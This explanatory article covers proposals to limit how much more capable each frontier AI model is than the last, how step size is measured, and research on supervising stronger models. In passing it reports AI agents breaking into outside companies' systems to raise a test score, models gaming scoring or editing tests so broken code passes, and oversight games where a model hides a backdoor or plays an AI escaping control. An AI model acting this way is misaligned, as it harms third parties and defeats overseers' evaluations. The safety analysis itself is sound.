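# Limiting how much more capable each new AI model is than the last

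## What a capability step is and where the idea of limiting it came from

A capability step is the difference in ability between one AI model and the next one a developer trains or releases. Limiting capability steps means making each new model only slightly more capable than the one before. The hope is that the people who test models, fix their faults and write rules for their use would never face a system very different from those they already know. The idea concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Interest has grown because those companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which could make the steps larger, more frequent, or both.

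### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) used in a fixed pattern of calculations (its architecture). In pre-training, usually the largest stage of training, computers process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that the model predicts the data better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations that training takes. It notes that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, one chip would take about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers use many thousands of chips at once, and training still takes weeks or months.

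Developers do not program a model's abilities by hand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and he calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. A developer that wants small steps can choose the compute, the data and the method, but it can only estimate the size of the step beforehand and measure it afterwards.

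Developers then post-train the model. They train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or completed tasks. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute, although fine-tuning usually took only around 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Those figures are from 2024, and the 1% is surely out of date for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering through large amounts of reinforcement learning. But a developer can still get a big step out of a model it has already pre-trained.

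Developers test models throughout this process with capability evaluations, which check what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes such tests at intervals throughout training and deployment. Employees usually get the model before customers do. During this stage, called internal deployment, they use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. The developer may then release the model to the public.

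Progress arrives in generations mostly because of how pre-training works. A large run ties up expensive machines for a long time and produces one set of parameters. Meanwhile, researchers find better algorithms, collect better data and install more chips, but much of that has to wait for the next run, so the improvements appear together. Post-training makes generations harder to tell apart, since a developer can revise the same pre-trained model several times and sell each revision under a new name.

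### Which two models

A claim that the next model is "only slightly better" is unclear unless it names the two models being compared. In an invented example, a developer finishes four models in a year, A, B, C and D, which score 100, 110, 130 and 135 on an agreed test. A and B come from one pre-training run and differ only in post-training. C and D come from a second run and also differ only in post-training. The company uses all four internally but releases only A and D.

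| Comparison | Models compared | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Between training runs | A and C, the first finished model from each run | 30 points |
| Between internal models | A and B, B and C, C and D | 10, 20 and 5 points |
| Between public releases | A and D | 35 points |

With the same models, this company would comply with a limit of 25 points per step if the limit applied to internal models, but would breach it if the limit applied to training runs or releases.

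The right comparison depends on who has to keep up. The company's own safety testers work with every internal model, so they face steps of 10, 20 and 5. A hospital, a school or a bank's security team encounters only A and D, so their step is from A to D. Regulators who can count chips and measure electricity use but cannot see inside the company may only be able to compare training runs.

Some proposals explicitly cover internal models as well as released ones. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, is a temporary, compulsory pause on improving both kinds of frontier model. If a rule covered only releases, a company could keep improving its models privately and using them for research, and outsiders would encounter all the accumulated improvement at once in the next release.

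### Step size, rate and level

People who want AI development to be more gradual often confuse three limits: one on the size of each increase, one on the total increase over a given period, and one on the level reached. A doctor prescribing a strong drug might use all three: raise the dose by at most 25 milligrams at a time, by at most 50 milligrams in any month, and never above 200 milligrams a day. With only the 25-milligram rule, the dose could go up every morning and reach 200 milligrams in eight days. With only the monthly rule, the dose could rise by 50 milligrams at once. With only the ceiling, the patient could start at 200 milligrams.

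For AI models, the 25-milligram rule corresponds to a limit on the capability step, the monthly rule to a limit on the rate of progress (capability gained per unit of time), and the 200-milligram rule to a ceiling on the level of capability. A simple relation connects step and rate:

rate of progress = average step size × number of steps per year

Halving the steps while doubling their number leaves the rate exactly where it was. Compute gives a concrete case. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer that trains one new model a year uses 4 times as much compute each time. One that trains every six months uses twice as much each time, and one that trains every three months uses about 1.4 times as much. All three are in the same place at the end of the year. (Compute is only an input, and turning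 it into a measure of ability means allowing for better algorithms, which is what the term "effective compute" is for.)

The limits also serve different purposes. Small steps mainly help testers and engineers, because what they learned from the last model is more likely to hold for the next one. A slower rate gives legislatures and security teams more time, which they need however many models appear in the meantime. A ceiling keeps some abilities from existing at all. A pause is a ceiling at the current level with an end date. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for something stronger, a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

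Whether a developer can take smaller steps without slowing down depends on how smoothly capability grows between one model and the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it grows smoothly. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a set of extracts from his January 2026 essay, includes the claim that "a smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive ability lay behind the public's swings between disappointment and excitement. If he is right, the size of a step depends largely on how often a developer finishes a model, and it could take smaller steps by finishing models more often. Pachocki's remark about surprising results suggests otherwise, at least for particular abilities. A new training method may bring most of its gain the first time it works, in which case more frequent releases would not divide that gain into smaller steps.

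### The two OpenAI statements of 2023

The best-known early calls for a limit on growth came from OpenAI, a company at the frontier. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He defined AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Most of the essay is about moving gradually. Altman argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. He wanted OpenAI to release less powerful versions first, a practice it calls iterative deployment, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". He also thought that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", with takeoff meaning the period when AI speeds up its own improvement.

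Altman raised the idea in half a sentence, writing that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" that goes into new models. He gave no figure, date or means of enforcement. He could have meant a cap on each step from one model to the next or a cap on growth per year, though the word "rate" suggests growth per year. Either cap would apply to compute rather than to capability itself, so better algorithms would let capability grow faster than compute even if every developer kept to the agreement.

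Three months later Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which deals with systems far more capable than AGI. They proposed two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a single project for many of the existing efforts to join, or the developers could agree that growth in capability at the frontier would be "limited to a certain rate per year", with a new organisation to back the agreement. The organisation would be something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Models below a significant capability threshold would be exempt.

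This limits the rate of progress, so a developer could use a whole year's allowance in one step and still comply. It also limits capability itself, which is closer than compute to what people worry about but much harder to measure. The founders did not say how anyone would establish that the frontier had moved by the permitted amount. They did not propose a ceiling, since they thought that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

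Neither statement proposed small steps as a binding rule. The February essay's case for gradual release includes the argument for small steps, but OpenAI presented gradual release as its own practice. It wanted other developers to agree to slower growth instead.

Critics noticed how far off the promised restraint was. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the February essay to an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to get everything right "at some indefinite point in the future". The criticism is fair, since the essay puts both the growth limit and independent review before training under "at some point". Amodei has since partly defended waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree.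 He compares studying alignment (whether an AI system tries to do what people want) in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His argument explains why OpenAI did not slow down in 2023, but not why developers spent the next three years without agreeing on what a limit would look like.

### Late 2026

The leading developers now release new models every few months, and version numbers (such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) are a poor guide to the size of a step. The larger change is that AI now does more of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

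Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August. People there still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Agents (models that act on their own over many steps) needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them between four and eight hours. That is some way short of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

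Calls for ways to slow AI development came in quick succession. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, while OpenAI held that no single lab should decide the pace. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Altman said the same month that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman now thought the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden around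 some of these new capability levels".

By September, Pachocki had written that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and Amodei had published his call for pacing, meaning slower improvement without a halt to training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay within nine hours on the day it appeared. The investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Amodei conceded that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

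Anthropic adopted a first limit at the end of November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short and compares the pause to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

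Both of Anthropic's measures act on the rate of progress, and neither caps the step from one model to the next. A run that starts six weeks late may produce a larger step if the company uses the time to find better methods. The waiting period also adds more total delay when the steps are smaller. Häggström supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the systems he fears. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. If Anthropic made the same progress in twelve steps of half the size, it would wait 168 days, so a developer in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the six larger steps.

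## How the size of a step is measured

A limit on step size needs a unit, and AI capability has no natural one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. This makes it hard to say whether a new model was a large or small step, or that one step was half the size of another. Developers and evaluators use four main substitutes, which often give different step sizes for the same pair of models.

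### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest to calculate:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Ten thousand A100 chips working at 40% of their top speed for 90 days perform about 10²⁵ operations. A developer knows these inputs roughly when it plans the run, so it can say in advance that the next model will use, for instance, three times as much compute as the last. Outsiders can check part of the claim if they can count the chips.

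The same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities, because algorithms differ and because post-training can add far more ability per operation than pre-training does. Better prompts or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work on long tasks) can also improve what a model does without using any training compute.

Compute used at run time weakens the measure further. A reasoning model does better if it has longer to think, and any model does better if it can try several times and someone can pick out the successful attempt. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. The model's training compute has not changed, but a defender faces a much more dangerous attacker. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards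 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a rough guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their AIs with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to count better methods as well as more chips. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pre-trained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. Anthropic used a fourfold increase as one trigger for a full round of safety tests.

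To estimate K, a developer trains several models of different sizes with the old method, plots their performance against their compute, and fits a curve to the points. It then tests the new model and extends the curve to estimate how much compute the old method would need to reach the same performance. K is that amount divided by the compute of the baseline model.

Suppose a new model is trained with 3 times as much compute as the old one, and its algorithms are 3 times as efficient, so one operation achieves as much as three did before. Its effective compute is 3 × 3 = 9 times the old model's. A rule that limited each step to 3 times the previous model's training compute would allow this model, although it is as good as a model trained with the old algorithms on 9 times the compute. A developer could also take the same effective step without any more compute, by finding algorithms that are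 9 times as efficient.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "relevant tasks". If a new method is worth 9 times more compute for programming but only 2 times more for biology, K depends on how much weight each subject gets. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets related to dangerous capabilities, but called the choice an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Extending the old curve also involves some guesswork, because nobody trains the enormous old-style model that the new one is supposed to match.

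The definition also covers only pre-trained models. Anthropic had no good metric for improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds, so six months' worth of them triggered a full assessment, however much they added. Under this rule, a breakthrough in the first month counts no more than six months of minor tweaks.

### Benchmarks and combined scores

The other measures are based on what a finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and each one works only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between the width of that range and precision within it. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but can't distinguish models far above or below it. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves few questions suited to any one level, so the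 results are noisy.

A simple formula shows what this does to a step. If C is a model's ability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and s how sharply scores rise with ability, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and s = 0.2, five models with abilities of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160 score about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Every step is 10 units of ability, but the scores rise by about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points.

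Something similar probably happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Judging by this test alone, AI would seem to have gone from almost no ability to near mastery in eight months. But the adapted setup alone added about 30 points to Astra's score, more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable on the standard setup.

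Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that better models no longer stand out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. If one model has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 link all three. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, and a model gets a higher index by doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a curve like the one above to each benchmark, so a reader can convert an index value back into expected scores.

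The index is better than any single test for comparing models released years apart, but it compresses many skills into one number. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can fit both results, so the paper uses four scales.

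Equal steps on the index may also have unequal effects. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that each extra ECI point must recently have sped up AI research more than the point before it. If so, limiting each model's gain to a fixed number of points would allow each step to speed up AI research more than the last.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can work.

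METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. In its simplest form, with t for the length of the task, h for the horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, this is

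chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

With a horizon of 5 hours and b = 1, a model would succeed on 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be an hour and a quarter. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every important model.

The measurements become unreliable at the frontier, where a step limit would need them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, or 2.4 times as long. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the figure for Opus 4.5 was exactly right, the step could have been anything from 1.06 to 13 times. Nobody could have used this result to enforce a rule that each model may at most double the horizon of the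 last.

METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The cause is a shortage of long tasks, since only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models succeed at more of the suite's tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

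Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon is therefore much easier from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so it does not change the ratio between two models' horizons. Time horizons are therefore better suited to limiting growth than to setting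 a ceiling in hours, though the ratio for any one pair of new models is very uncertain.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one task models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The step from one model to the next can be much larger in work that a computer can check than in work that needs judgment.

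### Claude Mythos Preview

A new model can also improve more at one skill than at another within the same field. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a special version of its index. Mythos Preview scored about as well as the trend since early 2025 predicted for a model released seven months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

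The evidence was much less clear for finding flaws, partly because no unsaturated benchmark measured the skill. Twenty-one notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

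Some of the public argument about Mythos came from comparing different models under one name. Several early results were for a checkpoint from before the April release, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Others came from benchmarks too nearly saturated to show a large difference.

The size of a step also depends on the baseline. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ramez Naam found Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether the analysis is meaningful. By Naam's figures, the step was large for Anthropic but small for the industry's frontier. Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that even a straight trend line does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact, because a small improvement can be enough to make an attack work from beginning to end.

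### Current growth rates

The oldest figures are for compute. Anthropic estimated that frontier training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024. It multiplied this by 2.8 for better algorithms and by 3 for post-training, which gives about 35-fold annual growth in effective compute. The post-training factor was an informal estimate. A factor of 1.5 would lower the total to about 18, and a factor of 6 would raise it to about 71. Reasoning models have since changed post-training so much that the 35-fold figure is a poor guide to 2026.

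Capability figures are more recent, and most of them show faster growth than before. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons grow about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, or 8 times a year. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the UK government estimates that cybersecurity capabilities double every four months, down from every eight.

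The most important estimate for general capability covers only Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR found the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The internal models show this faster trend, while public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

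The acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it in three metrics that focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration in a fourth metric, WeirdML, but there was too little early data for a firm conclusion.

### Timing and gaming

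Training compute is the only one of the four measures that a developer can know with much confidence before training. The developer can forecast the other three, but has to test the model to measure them.

| Measure | When it is available | How a developer could make a step look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Get more of the gain from algorithms, post-training and run-time compute |
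| Effective compute | As a forecast before training; as an estimate during and after pre-training | Choose tasks on which the new method helps least |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | After training, once the model has scores on several benchmarks | Publish scores from nearly saturated tests, or from runs with little thinking time |
| Time horizon | After training and usually at least one to two weeks of testing | Test with a weak scaffold or too small a budget for long tasks |

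Developers now want high scores, so evaluators mostly look for inflated ones. METR, for example, checks for runs in which a model got credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In June 2026 it could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case that Metavert lists under cheating. Under a step limit, a developer close to the maximum would want its new model to score low. It could achieve this without falsifying anything, since Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 were 30 points apart and both were genuine. Outside testers who choose the setup themselves, as METR does, would make this harder if they get access to the model before its release.

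## Why smaller steps might make models safer, and where the argument fails

Small steps are meant to let a developer find each problem while it is still easy to notice and fix. For example, a coding model might sometimes edit the tests that check its work so that broken code passes. If the edits are clumsy, an engineer notices them, the developer changes the training, and the next model behaves better. If the developer had jumped straight to a far more capable model, the edits might have been good enough to fool the engineer.

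This works only if four conditions hold:

1. The problem appears mildly before it appears severely.
2. Someone looks for it.
3. There is time to repair it before the next step.
4. The repair still works on the next model.

With smaller steps, a problem is more likely to appear in a mild form first, because there are more models between the harmless one and the dangerous one. A repair is also more likely to last, because the next model resembles the one the developer repaired. But smaller steps don't make anyone look for problems, and on their own they don't give developers more time for repairs.

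Smaller steps may even make problems harder to find. Twice as many models need twice as many rounds of testing, and staff who have seen ten harmless models in a row may test the eleventh less carefully. Small changes are also harder to detect. Suppose testers notice a rise in test-tampering only when the rate goes up by at least 3 percentage points from one model to the next. If it rises by 2 points per model, they will miss every increase, and the rate will be 20 points higher after ten models. Testers can catch this if they also compare each model with a fixed older one.

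### Time for repairs

At a given rate of progress, smaller steps have to come more often:

step = rate of progress × interval between models

A developer that produces a new model every three months instead of every six makes each step half as large but gains no time for repairs, because its engineers have three months for each round instead of six.

The repairs may be smaller too, but some of the work takes about as long for any model. If a round of testing takes four weeks and repairs start afterwards, a developer with two models a year has 22 weeks for repairs after each round, or 44 weeks a year. With eight models a year, it has two and a half weeks after each round, or 20 weeks a year.

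A minimum gap between models does protect some time, but growth in compute multiplies, so a limit can be much looser than it sounds. If each step may be at most K-fold and the steps must be at least m months apart, then

maximum growth per year = K^(12/m)

A 4-fold limit with a six-month minimum gap permits 4 × 4 = 16-fold growth a year. The training compute of leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, so the rule would not have slowed a developer on that trend. A 2-fold limit with the same gap would hold growth to fourfold a year, and so would a 4-fold limit with a twelve-month gap. The 2-fold limit makes each step smaller, while the twelve-month gap gives engineers longer to work on each model.

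The 4-fold limit would be slightly more restrictive if it applied to effective compute. At Anthropic's old estimate of 35-fold growth a year, effective compute takes about 4.7 months to grow fourfold, so a six-month gap would delay each step by just under six weeks.

More frequent steps also mean more occasions for something to go wrong. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for the case in which any single failure would mean losing control of AI permanently. If p is the chance of failure in each round and τ is the time between rounds, the chance of still being in control after time t is

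P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a 5% risk every six months, the chance of getting through every step safely falls to one half in just under seven years. With a 2.5% risk every three months, it takes almost exactly as long. Halving the step therefore makes development safer only if it more than halves the risk per step. It probably does if the danger comes mainly from surprise, since people can often handle a small surprise without any harm, but not if each new model carries some fixed risk, such as an engineer setting up the test environment wrongly.

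### Whether capability grows smoothly

Google DeepMind's safety plan explicitly depends on problems arriving gradually. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning they expect general AI capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They think a single step from the chatbots of the time to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely cause some major problem nobody had foreseen.

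If capability is continuous in this sense, DeepMind can test its safety methods on each model and find flawed assumptions as they start to matter. It can also prepare for the abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several rounds of scaling and leave the rest for later.

Even if capabilities improve continuously as compute grows, a developer that uses 1,000 times more compute in its next run will still produce a much more capable model. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume that the inputs grow fairly gradually. A limit on step size would make that gradual growth a requirement.

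Advocates of smaller steps can tolerate some sudden jumps in ability, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Jumps are too frequent if the developer can't deal with each one. A jump in one narrow ability worries them less than a jump in every ability, because the model's other abilities will still limit what it can do.

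Their evidence is fairly good for general capability. They cite Owen's 2024 finding that scores on broad benchmarks were predictable to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. That is still a large error, since a developer that forecasts a score of 40% and gets 60% has had little warning. Gadre and colleagues did much better in the same year, predicting a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point with 20 times less compute than the model itself used.

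Individual tasks are less predictable. On some, larger models make no visible progress and then improve abruptly, which researchers call emergence. Most reported jumps are below 50 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few from chance to above 90%. They describe two: GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. In both cases, compute had grown roughly tenfold or more between the models compared. This is some of the better evidence for small steps, because three models in between, each with about 1.8 times the compute of the last, might well have revealed the ability while it was still developing.

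Part of the abruptness comes from how tests are scored. If a test gives marks only for a completely correct answer, successive models can get steadily closer to it and still score zero. A finer measure would reveal this progress, but Shah and colleagues concede that researchers may find the right one only after the ability has appeared. They also note that many studies of emergence hold the scaffold fixed, and that better scaffolds and post-training might produce larger jumps.

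Other people expect a sudden jump, where a model either has some core ability to reason far beyond its training data or doesn't. What developers learned from earlier models would then stop applying, and smaller steps would help very little because there would be no intermediate models to observe. If capabilities instead rise continuously, even if steeply, there would be intermediate models, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. Developers would get several attempts at alignment, and could use models they already trust to help with slightly stronger ones.

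Shah and colleagues discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which improves AI could set off growth so rapid that it amounts to a jump. They agree that this could happen in calendar time, but still expect progress to be continuous relative to inputs, because the research effort going into AI would be growing just as quickly. They propose having AI do much of the safety work too, so that enough gets done between one model and the next even when there are few weeks between them. This could keep a developer's own repairs on schedule, but a legislature or a hospital can't speed up in the same way.

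### Supervising a model stronger than the supervisor

Once models do work that people can't check, people have to find and fix problems in systems more capable than themselves. A long-standing proposal is to do this in stages. People align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Researchers have tested parts of this proposal by using weak models in place of human supervisors.

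Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did the first large study, at OpenAI. A weak model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A stronger model trained on those flawed labels. They compared its accuracy with that of the weak model and with that of the same strong model trained on correct answers:

gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

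Suppose a weak model scores 60% and a strong model would score 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the effect of a wider gap between the two depended on the task. On chess puzzles, strong models could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size and almost nothing when it was one of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, larger strong models recovered more, and the largest often recovered over half. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task developers use in training assistants, the models usually recovered about 10%, and hardly ever more than 20% even when the gap was small.

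Burns and colleagues then tested the staged approach by passing the supervision through two models of intermediate size. This clearly helped in chess, but in preliminary experiments it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task. That fits the earlier results, since chess was the only case where a wider gap had clearly been the problem. On the language tasks, it helped far more to change the training method by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

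Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, repeated the test of intermediate models with a newer method, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores them piece by piece. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to do mathematics, then had it teach larger models from the same family. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 77.7% when the smallest model taught it directly, and 76.8% when the teaching first passed through models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All eight chains they tried did worse than direct teaching, with reported shortfalls of 0.5 to 2.7 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the intermediate steps didn't help in any of them and probably did little harm.

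A wide gap did matter when the student began by copying the teacher's solutions. Copying lowered the scores of the students with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 6.6, 15.7 and 19.4 points, so the most capable student lost the most. In 2023, Burns and colleagues had similarly found that when the gap was wide, the strong model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. A developer may therefore be able to cope with a wider gap by changing how it supervises. But none of the students in these two studies was trying to deceive anyone, and the scores measured skill at a task.

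In the experiments of Engels and colleagues, the stronger model works against its supervisor. They had 14 language models play four games:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it.
- **Wargames:** a model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and another tries to stop it.

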